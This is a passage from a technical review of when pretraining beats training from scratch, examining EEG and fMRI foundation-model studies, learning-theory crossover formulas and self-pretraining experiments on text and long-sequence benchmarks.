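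The team measured the gain at the final epoch, so any randomly initialized copy that was still improving might have closed part of the gap with longer training, as happened on COCO in 2018. Training for a fixed number of epochs could also, by itself, make the gain rise with the number of labels. With 2% of the labels, an epoch has a fiftieth of the training steps, so neither network moves far from its starting point. With all the labels, the pretrained network may have enough steps to finish learning while the randomly initialized one doesn't.

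TUSL is a partial counterexample, because networks designed for supervised training also did badly on it. Five of them scored between 48% and 63% when trained with all the labels. Jeon and colleagues, using their own settings, got an AUROC of only 0.535 with EEGNet, a small convolutional network widely used for EEG. Pretraining may therefore have given a real advantage on TUSL, although some of it could come from overlap with the pretraining data. TUSL belongs to a large hospital archive, and five of the six models that Jeon and colleagues tested had recordings from that archive in their pretraining data.

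### Six models, their untrained copies and band power

Jeon and colleagues tested five published models and one of their own. For the frozen probe, they averaged each encoder's outputs over the window, fitted a linear classifier, and used validation data to choose which layer to read from. Choosing the layer on test data would have raised the best scores by 0.034 on average, as large as many of the gains. They ran the same procedure on a copy of each encoder with random weights.

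Their other baseline, band power, replaces the network with the signal's strength at each electrode in five frequency ranges, from slow waves below 4 cycles per second to fast activity above 30, and fits the same classifier to these values. The table gives each frozen pretrained encoder's gain over its untrained copy, in AUROC for the P300, balanced accuracy for sleep, macro-F1 for emotion and accuracy for motor imagery.

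| Model | P300 | Sleep stages | Emotion | Motor imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | +0.065 | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.057 |
| LaBraM | +0.058 | +0.048 | +0.032 | +0.052 |
| EEGPT | −0.052 | −0.033 | −0.003 | −0.100 |
| LUNA | +0.046 | −0.024 | −0.008 | −0.028 |
| LuMamba | +0.047 | −0.035 | −0.005 | not run |
| Their own model | +0.032 | +0.006 | +0.005 | +0.005 |

On sleep and emotion, pretraining made three of the six models slightly worse. The highest sleep score in the comparison, 0.601, came from an untrained copy of LuMamba. But whether pretraining helped depended more on the model than on the task. It improved CBraMod and LaBraM on all four tasks and made EEGPT worse on all four.

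Band power beat every pretrained encoder on emotion and motor imagery. On motor imagery it reached about 0.515 accuracy, while the best pretrained encoder reached 0.370 and guessing gives 0.25. EEGNet trained from random weights reached 0.552, so the windows contained the information, but a linear classifier couldn't use it in the form the frozen encoders produced.

A scaling error in the first layer of the researchers' own model gave more evidence of this. Filters meant to pass signals of 2 to 100 cycles per second passed only those below one cycle per second, while imagined movements mainly change rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second. The model still ranked first among the frozen encoders on motor imagery. Its untrained copy scored almost as well, so its lead came from the architecture.

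After full fine-tuning, 23 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset had a positive average gain over five seeds. If pretraining had no effect, about 15 would be positive by chance. Only five gains were more than twice the standard deviation between seeds, Jeon and colleagues' threshold for a clear gain. One loss, LUNA's on the Alzheimer's data, was also more than twice the standard deviation.

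This bar is stricter than the usual 5% significance test. An average over five seeds varies much less than a single run, so a gain exactly at the bar has a t-statistic of 4, when 2.8 is enough for significance. With the usual 95% intervals, seven gains and two losses were distinguishable from zero, and five of these nine remained so after a correction for testing 30 combinations. Most gains missed the bar mainly because the tests were noisy. The Alzheimer's dataset, for instance, has 347 training windows and only four people in its test set, and LaBraM's gain on it was 0.143 with a standard deviation of 0.166.

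The comparison of labelled set sizes used only frozen encoders, on three datasets. Averaged over the 18 combinations of encoder and dataset, the gain from pretraining was 0.008 with 10% of the labels, 0.002 with 25%, 0.004 with 50% and −0.004 with all of them. EEGPT pulls these averages down because it did worse than its untrained copy on all three datasets. Without it, the average gain stayed at about 0.02 as the share of labels increased.

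### How both results could hold

CBraMod is the only model for which both studies compare fine-tuning with training from scratch. In Jeon and colleagues' results, it gained from fine-tuning on all five datasets, by 0.096 on average. That is close to the 8.2-point average gain for the ten models in EEG-Arena, although the two studies use different measures. Jeon and colleagues' average over all 30 combinations was much lower, at about 0.033, because LUNA and LuMamba did worse with fine-tuning than with training from scratch. Their results might have been more favourable to pretraining if they had tested the same ten models as EEG-Arena.

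The two studies also agree on TUSL, where CBraMod's fine-tuning gain was 22 points of balanced accuracy in EEG-Arena and 0.147 AUROC in the October study. But the October gain had a standard deviation of 0.141 between seeds, so Jeon and colleagues didn't count it as clear. A consistent gain of a few points can be detectable in an average over ten models and dozens of tasks but not in most single combinations of model and task.

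These conclusions about label size don't directly contradict each other, since EEG-Arena's rising gain is for full fine-tuning, while the flat gain of Jeon and colleagues is for frozen encoders, whose untrained copies don't get better features from more labels. But that difference can't fully explain the results. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) fine-tuned both a pretrained and a random copy of REVE-base with all the labels. Compared with freezing the encoders, this raised Cohen's kappa (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect agreement) by 0.05 for the pretrained copy and 0.06 for the random one, so the gap between them barely changed.

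*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports mixed results from a smaller test, which compares pretrained and random weights for two models on the Sternberg short-term memory task. The scores are balanced accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten splits of the participants.

| Model | Starting point | Full fine-tuning | Only the final layers trained |
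|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | Random | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| NeuroRVQ | Pretrained | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| REVE | Random | 57.3 | 52.8 |
| REVE | Pretrained | 65.8 | 64.8 |

Pretraining raised REVE's score after fine-tuning by 8.5 points and NeuroRVQ's by 4.7, but the pretrained NeuroRVQ still performed better. Trained from random weights, EEGNet scored 63.5 and REVE 57.3. REVE's gain is therefore large partly because the network trains badly from scratch, as in EEG-Arena.

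There is little direct evidence on how much a shared learning rate inflates the gain. Jeon and colleagues tested shared rates only for LUNA on the Alzheimer's data. The random copy scored 0.935 with its own higher rate and between 0.947 and 0.950 with the lower shared ones, so the lower rate did not hurt it in this case. They used only 347 training windows, so this may not hold for larger datasets. Any bias in EEG-Arena could be small or could account for much of the 8.2 points. Repeating EEG-Arena's comparison on a truly fixed test set, with a separately tuned rate and a longer schedule for the random copies, would settle this.

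### Why the gain depends on the task

The mix of tasks in a benchmark also affects the average gain from pretraining. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared 23 frozen pretrained encoders with randomly initialized copies on 34 datasets. The gain in kappa was 0.162 for sleep staging and 0.105 for clinical tasks, but 0.029 for motor imagery and −0.002 for event-related potentials. A ceiling effect can't explain the low gains, since pretraining raised the motor imagery score from 0.07 to 0.10, while EEGNet trained from scratch reached 0.41.

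When they also gave both classifiers standard measurements of the signal, such as band power (the strength of each frequency band) and how the electrodes vary together, the average gain fell from 0.070 to 0.002. For sleep and clinical tasks, band power alone accounted for most of the drop. This fits with Jeon and colleagues' encoders having trouble beating band power.

To see what a model learns from pretraining, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues scrambled the recordings by shifting the wave at each frequency by a random amount, the same at every electrode. This keeps the strength of each rhythm and the relations between electrodes, but destroys the shape and timing of events. They pretrained a small REVE model to fill in hidden parts of scrambled recordings, then tested it on normal ones. It scored 0.349 on average, compared with 0.347 after pretraining on normal recordings and 0.146 with random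 weights.

When trained with labels on scrambled recordings, EEGNet fell to chance on event-related potentials and lost most of its accuracy on motor imagery, but barely changed on sleep and clinical tasks. So masked prediction on EEG seems to teach the network mostly about rhythms, which is enough to classify sleep stages but not to detect a P300, where the timing of the voltage change matters. Adding labels during pretraining let the same encoder learn the missing information, but it lost most of that gain when pretraining continued with masked prediction alone.

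The results for event-related potentials still conflict. Five of the six models in Jeon and colleagues' table gained between 0.03 and 0.07 on the P300 with frozen encoders. In EEG-Arena, fine-tuned ST-EEGFormer-small scored 75.7% on a P300 task, compared with 58.9% from random weights. The near-zero average in the larger comparison covers many encoders and may hide differences between them. REVE, for example, kept a gain of 0.066 on event-related potentials even when both classifiers had the standard measurements.

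### More hours of EEG

The EEG-Arena study also varied the amount of unlabelled data, pretraining REVE-base (69 million weights) on six amounts of EEG from 600 to 30,000 hours and fine-tuning each version on the same tasks. The average score rose by 6.69 points when the test windows came from people who were also in the labelled training data, and by 4.22 points when they came from new people. These gains are about 1.2 and 0.75 points per doubling of the pretraining data, and the study reported no plateau.

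The experiment avoids the main weakness of the comparison with training from scratch, because every version starts from pretrained weights. The team kept the architecture, pretraining task and optimiser the same, but they don't say whether all six versions trained for the same number of steps. If each made the same number of passes over its data, the 30,000-hour version trained 50 times as long as the smallest, and some of the improvement could come from the longer training, as it did for DINO on small image collections.

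In versions pretrained on more data, fine-tuning changed the weights less but the outputs more. The team interprets this as a sign that small weight changes have more effect when the starting point is better. Published models did not improve steadily with model size. REVE-base did better than REVE-large, which has 408 million weights, and the smallest ST-EEGFormer beat the two larger ones on recordings with ordinary electrode references. Published models also differ in training data and settings, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

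### Data and model size in fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, a slow and indirect sign of activity. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied both model size and the amount of pretraining data, using the same training recipe throughout. They reduced each recording to the average signal in 100 regions of the cortex and pretrained transformers to give matching representations to different excerpts of the same recording. The six pretraining sets ranged from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and the encoders had from about 2 million to 92 million weights.

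Ye and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding participants with all their recordings, keeping each source dataset's share the same. They scored frozen encoders on 12 tasks, such as estimating age and recognising autism or Alzheimer's disease. For each task, they fitted a regression with a term for the product of data and model size, whose coefficient is positive if larger models gain more from extra data. Averaged over the tasks, the coefficient was 0.123 halfway through training and 0.239 at the end, so comparisons made early in training would understate the effect. The 95% interval for the increase, 0.006 to 0.216, only just excludes zero.

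Larger encoders therefore benefited more from additional recordings, as ViT-Small did with photographs. This could be why some larger EEG models perform worse than expected, though nobody has run the equivalent grid of experiments for EEG.

Among models trained with equal computation, using more data was better than using a larger model on eight of the 12 tasks, and the difference was unclear on the other four. This was mostly because increasing model size hurt performance. For estimating age in one dataset, for example, the coefficient was 0.026 for data and −0.137 for model size. A larger model gets fewer training steps on a fixed computation budget, and most of these models did worse as a result. When the researchers left out the smallest budgets, more data was still clearly better on only six tasks.

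They also fitted a formula for the average error on five of the tasks:

E = E∞ + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

E∞ is the floor. D′ is the effective amount of data, in which the first pass over the recordings counts in full and later passes count for less and less:

D′ = D·[1 + R·(1 − exp(−(e − 1)/R))]

D is the number of recordings, e is the number of passes, and R is a fitted constant. D′ can't exceed D·(1 + R), however many passes the network makes. N′ is a similar effective model size, which counts weights fully only up to the number the data can support. The formula can therefore describe a large model whose performance is limited by a small dataset, unlike the additive formulas fitted to photographs and to single cells.

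On training runs left out of the fit, the formula's typical error was 0.0130, compared with 0.0195 for a version that treated every repeated pass as new data. The correction for model size improved the prediction by only 2.9%, and the data didn't determine its constant precisely. Ye and colleagues use the formula only within the range they tested and don't present it as a general scaling law.

They did use it to choose models. With a limit of about 2 × 10^18 operations, they chose an encoder with 10.4 million weights, which had the best average on six tasks whose scores they had not used to choose it. The 111-million-weight BrainLM, which took about 100 times the computation, did worse on average but better at recognising Alzheimer's disease (76.4% against 67.1%). All these comparisons are between pretrained encoders, so they show how best to use a given amount of computation for pretraining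 on fMRI, but they don't measure how much pretraining adds to an untrained network.

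## Why the advantage shrinks and why it sometimes does not

The gain from pretraining shrank as the labelled set grew for rendered images, speech and Python code. It lasted through all of ImageNet's labels for large vision transformers, and it rose for fine-tuned EEG models. Researchers have two main explanations for the effect of pretraining. The statistical explanation is that the encoder learns from unlabelled data what it would otherwise have to learn from labels, so pretraining loses its value once labels are plentiful. The optimisation explanation is that pretraining gives the weights a starting point from which training reaches solutions that it misses from random weights, and adding labels does not necessarily remove that advantage.

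### What the labels have to teach

In learning theory, a trained predictor's excess error is how much worse it does on new data than the best predictor of the same kind. In simple cases this error is proportional to C/n, where n is the number of labels and C is the complexity of the learning problem, roughly the number of quantities that training must estimate. Pretraining can help if it leaves fewer quantities to estimate from the labels.

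Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, proved that pretraining can reduce error in a model where a few hidden factors drive many measurements, as ten economic trends might drive a thousand share prices. The value to predict depends only on the factors. A regression that uses only the n labelled examples estimates one coefficient for each of the d measurements, so its excess error is proportional to d/n. Their method first uses m unlabelled examples to learn how the r factors relate to the measurements. It then keeps that relation fixed and estimates only r coefficients from the labels, so its excess error is proportional to d/m + r/n. With 1,000 measurements, 10 factors, a million unlabelled examples and 10,000 labelled ones, and ignoring constants, the excess error is 0.002 with pretraining and 0.1 without it.

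Earlier results have the same form but cover pretraining with labels from other tasks. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a network learns a shared representation of k numbers from T source tasks with n₁ labelled examples each. A new task with n₂ labels then has an excess error of about C/(n₁T) + k/n₂. Older bounds improved only with the number of source tasks, however many examples each one had. This bound also improves with n₁ because it assumes that the source tasks are varied enough to cover every direction of the representation. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) measures this variety with a number, the task diversity ν, and divides the encoder's share of the error by it. If the source tasks use only some of the features, ν is small and the bound is weak.

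Unlabelled data, unlike labelled source tasks, may contain no information about which representation is useful. Suppose the inputs are lists of independent random numbers and the useful representation is a particular mixture of them. Every mixture is compatible with the same inputs, so even a billion unlabelled examples would not help identify the right one. Ge and colleagues use this example to show that their theorem needs an "informative" condition. Under this condition, a model that matches the inputs closely must also recover the representation, up to changes that the final layer can undo, such as renaming clusters. EEG models pretrained by masked prediction seem to break this condition for event-related potentials, because they learn about rhythms while the task depends on timing.

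### A formula for the crossover point

The theorems above assume that the representation learned in pretraining is also the right one for the final task. Real pretraining data rarely fit so well. A simple correction adds a mismatch b, the error that a frozen encoder keeps however many labelled or unlabelled examples one adds. The two excess errors are then

from scratch: C/n

frozen pretrained encoder: k/n + C/m + b

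Setting them equal gives the crossover point,

n* = (C − k)/(b + C/m).

If we use the invented values C = 10,000, k = 100, b = 0.01 and m = 1,000,000, then C/m is also 0.01, and n* = 9,900/0.02 = 495,000 labels.

With 50,000 labels, the frozen encoder's error is 0.002 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.022, compared with 0.2 for training from scratch. Raising m tenfold cuts the frozen error to 0.013. Another tenfold increase cuts it only to 0.0121, and no amount of unlabelled data takes it below 0.012. The error therefore plateaus while pretraining is still far ahead. Unlimited unlabelled data would only double the crossover point, to 990,000 labels. Once the error has plateaued, reducing the mismatch helps more than adding examples.

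The crossover n* increases with encoder complexity C, but not in proportion, because a larger encoder also needs more unlabelled data. With C = 40,000 and everything else unchanged, n* is 798,000.

Full fine-tuning changes the outcome because labels can now correct the encoder. Suppose fine-tuning optimally combines two independent estimates of the encoder. The pretrained estimate has error v = b + C/m, and an estimate from the labels alone would have error u = (C − k)/n. Their combined error is uv/(u + v), which is smaller than either, and the final layer still adds k/n.

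| Labels | From scratch | Frozen encoder | Ideal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.2000 | 0.0220 | 0.0202 |
| 200,000 | 0.0500 | 0.0205 | 0.0147 |
| 495,000 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.0102 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0201 | 0.0040 |

Past the crossover, the frozen encoder falls further and further behind a network trained from scratch. The fine-tuned network never falls behind, but its gain shrinks towards zero. Newell and Deng found this convergence more often than any other outcome.

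In the ideal case, ignoring the small error from the final layer, a pretrained network has the same error as a from-scratch network with C/(b + C/m) extra labels, here 500,000, whatever the size of the labelled set. If the same were true of language models, the exponent α in the formula that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to Python code would be 0. The two exponents they measured are close to that, at 0.18 or less. The English-to-Chinese experiments do not fit this prediction, because the effective data transferred grew roughly in proportion to the number of Chinese tokens.

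### What the formula leaves out

The formula is an illustration, and its inputs are hard to measure for a real network. C is not the number of weights. The largest vision transformer in the 2021 masked autoencoder experiments had 632 million weights and learned from 1.28 million labels, so counting every weight would make C/n absurdly large.

The theorems behind it also give upper limits on the error, with constants that can be very large. In the result for hidden factors, D bounds the size of the true coefficients. If D is 2, the theorem multiplies d/m by more than 250,000 and r/n by only 25. A crossover calculated from two such limits is weak evidence of where the real error curves meet.

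The 1/n rate is also an assumption. Errors fall this fast in regression with well-behaved data, but the general bounds of Ge and colleagues and of Tripuraneni and colleagues contain square roots, such as √(C/n). Using square roots with the same invented numbers moves the crossover only from 495,000 to about 670,000 labels. With unlimited unlabelled data, however, it moves the crossover from 990,000 to 81 million.

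The theory also assumes that the network can learn the right representation, that labelled and unlabelled examples are drawn independently, and that training finds the best fit to the available data. Examples are not independent when many come from one source, such as cells from the same donor. The optimisation account does not assume that training finds the best fit.

### Pretraining on the labelled data itself

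Researchers can separate the two accounts with self-pretraining, which means pretraining on only the inputs of the labelled dataset and then training on the same examples with labels. Since m = n, the frozen encoder's error in the formula is (C + k)/n + b, which is always more than C/n. So if pretraining helps only by supplying extra examples, self-pretraining should never help.

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tried it on ten text datasets with ELECTRA-small, a language model of 14 million weights. They compared it with random weights and with the published ELECTRA-small, which had learned from 13 GB of Wikipedia and books. Six of the ten results, in per cent accuracy, are:

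| Dataset | Text | Random weights | Self-pretrained | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 27 MB | 91.75 | 94.34 | 93.72 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 43 MB | 82.93 | 90.66 | 90.34 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 65 MB | 65.49 | 78.39 | 82.29 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 139 MB | 50.00 | 97.53 | 97.30 |
| Discovery (linking words) | 293 MB | 17.00 | 22.38 | 24.55 |
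| Amazon reviews (positive or negative) | 1,427 MB | 93.86 | 96.27 | 96.13 |

Across the ten datasets, self-pretraining gave on average 103.7% of the published model's gain, and it beat that model on seven. Dataset size made no clear difference, and self-pretraining still removed 39% of the errors on the largest dataset. On PAWS, the network with random weights and the larger model RoBERTa-base both scored exactly 50%, which looks more like a failure to start learning than a shortage of labels.

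Krishna and colleagues tested whether the network benefited from seeing the same examples twice. They split four datasets into random halves, pretrained on one half and fine-tuned on either. Fine-tuning on the same half used for pretraining gave no consistent benefit. On QQP, networks pretrained on one half scored about 84.5% and those pretrained on the other about 88.6%, whichever half they were fine-tuned on. Random halves of one dataset should be interchangeable, so the four-point difference probably comes from variation between pretraining runs, and gains of a point or two in the table deserve some caution.

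Pretraining on outside text helps more on harder tasks. On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, ELECTRA-small's F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, was 15.8 from random weights, 63.0 after self-pretraining and 76.0 for the published model. On four tasks of this harder kind, self-pretraining gave between 40% and 78% of the usual gain. Krishna and colleagues don't conclude that large text collections are useless, and they cite GPT-3's ability to do tasks without examples as evidence that knowledge does transfer.

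Pretraining on the target dataset itself can also help with images. *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (2021) reports a gain of 0.5 in detection AP from pretraining on COCO's own images. The masked autoencoder's gains on ImageNet likewise came from pretraining on ImageNet itself.

An extension of the statistical account could explain some of this. A photograph has one label but thousands of pixels to predict, so the encoder may learn more from each example through masked prediction than through classification. The C in C/m would then be smaller than the C in C/n, and self-pretraining could help when labels are few. This would still not explain why the gain depends so much on the architecture.

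*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) measured the effect of self-pretraining on Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with very long inputs. Earlier work had reported an average accuracy of 53.7% for a small transformer trained from scratch, and the same design reached 81.3% with self-pretraining. A larger transformer with a better way of encoding position rose from 74.3% to 86.2%. S4, a network whose design already helps it carry information over long distances, rose only from 86.1% to 86.8%. But on one task, which presents each image as a single line of 65,536 pixels, self-pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1%.

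Extra computation does not explain the transformer's gain from self-pretraining. Amos and colleagues trained each model on the flattened images for 150 epochs in total, either entirely with labels or with the first fifth used for self-pretraining. The transformer scored 75.0% without self-pretraining and 84.5% with it, while S4 scored 87.8% and 87.2%.

They also trained S4 on 0.5% to 100% of the training examples in two tasks. Self-pretraining helped modestly with all the data and by as much as 30% on small subsets. The gain can therefore shrink as labels increase, even without extra unlabelled data.

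### Solutions that random starts miss

The dispute over optimisation predates transformers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) says that carefully scaled random weights and better training methods had made pretraining unnecessary for the best scores, but it reviews results in which pretraining still improved both optimisation and generalisation. *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference* (2017) says that with very large datasets, part of the training time is spent learning what pretraining would have supplied. This is consistent with the 2018 COCO experiments, in which a longer training schedule erased the gain from pretraining.

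The formula can also include an optimisation gain from pretraining. If training from scratch settles on a solution that is worse by o, however many labels it has, its error is C/n + o, and it overtakes a frozen encoder at (C − k)/(b + C/m − o) labels. With the earlier numbers, o = 0.01 moves this crossover from 495,000 to 990,000 labels, and there is no crossover if o is 0.02 or more.

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* traces such a gain to particular weights. In a transformer, the query and key weights determine how much attention each position in the input gives to the others. The researchers self-pretrained a single-layer transformer, loaded only some of the pretrained weights, initialized the rest randomly, and then trained with labels. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five seeds. In PathFinder, the task is to decide whether a line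 connects two points in a drawing.

| Pretrained weights loaded | CIFAR-10 as a line of pixels | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 67.2 |
| All | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| Only query and key | 60.7 | 70.4 |
| All except query and key | 50.2 | 67.9 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the query and key weights. After self-pretraining, these weights made each position attend mostly to its neighbours, whereas random weights spread attention almost evenly over the whole input. Pretraining on a dataset other than the benchmark also helped somewhat, so some of the useful knowledge is not specific to the benchmark data.

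The researchers also prove, in a simplified model, why training on labels may fail to teach this. The classifier averages the outputs of all positions before it predicts. Suppose position 5 gives slightly more attention to position 6, and position 90 gives position 6 less by the same amount. Position 6 contributes the same total as before, so the average and the prediction do not change. When attention starts out even, the slope of the label loss is therefore exactly zero for every balanced change like this, and gradient descent does not make such changes. Masked prediction scores each position separately, and paying attention to a similar neighbour improves the guess at a hidden pixel, so the slope is not zero.

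The proof covers only one starting point and attention that does not depend on the input. In practice, random weights produce attention that is only approximately even, so a model trained on labels may learn the pattern slowly instead of never. A built-in preference for neighbours can also replace part of the pretraining. On CIFAR-10, one such design raised from-scratch accuracy from 50.1% to 59.4%, though self-pretraining with the ordinary design reached 72.2%. On PathFinder, where the line can extend across the whole picture, that design and a similar one fell to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

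The two studies of Long Range Arena disagree about why training from scratch does worse. In the 2026 experiments, training accuracy was much lower from scratch, which suggests an optimisation problem. Amos and colleagues found that most of their from-scratch runs fitted the training data almost perfectly, so they attribute the advantage of pretraining to better generalisation. Network size may explain the difference. Amos and colleagues took their small-network baselines from earlier work and ran their own on larger transformers, which can memorise the training set without learning useful attention. The small networks in the 2026 study apparently could not memorise it. Either way, the network trained from scratch ends up with poor attention, which lowers its training score as well as its test score unless it is large enough to memorise the training set.

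### The accounts against the cases

The simulated particle jets match the statistical account most closely. As labels increased, training from scratch caught up with the fine-tuned network and overtook the frozen one, as in the invented table above. The account also explains the time series results, where the baseline was an untrained encoder. Both encoders are frozen, so fitting the final layer adds the same k/n error to each, and the difference between them doesn't change with n. On the seismograms, the gain hardly changed as labels increased. It did shrink on the two phone-motion datasets, so the error from fitting the final layer isn't always the same for both encoders.

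In the ideal case, extra unlabelled data help less when labels are plentiful, because fine-tuning on those labels has already corrected much of the encoder. The experiment on outlining pets showed this pattern, which the additive formula fitted to images can't reproduce.

The large vision transformers need a further explanation. Their gains came from self-pretraining and grew with network size. Two of the three already overfit when trained from scratch, so they could fit the training data but generalised poorly to new images, as Amos and colleagues describe for long sequences. A plain optimisation failure is more likely for REVE, the EEG model that learned little from random weights even with all the labels, though a poorly chosen learning rate would produce the same result.

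Several results fit neither account well. Full fine-tuning should remove the mismatch, but speech recognisers for Hungarian, Mandarin and Hindi did worse after pretraining on English when they were trained on all their transcripts, SimCLR pretraining lowered scores on COCO, and small language models never recovered from ossification. In these cases the pretrained weights seem to be a bad starting point as well as an inaccurate one, so pretraining hinders optimisation instead of helping it. The rise of the EEG gain from almost nothing is also hard to explain. An optimisation gain can persist as labels increase, but the formula still predicts that the total gain will fall towards that level. A flat start to the learning curve would produce a rise, and so would noisy test sets.

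scGPT, the single-cell model, is the hardest case for the statistical account, since it had many pretraining cells and small labelled sets but no measurable gain. The formula can accommodate it if the mismatch is large, or if the task is so simple that C is hardly bigger than k. The second explanation has some support, since predicting the average of all altered cells beat the network. But this flexibility is a weakness. Anyone can choose b after seeing the result, and none of the experiments estimated C, k and b beforehand. A real test would fit them on small labelled sets at several pretraining set sizes, predict the crossover, and then add labels until the curves meet.
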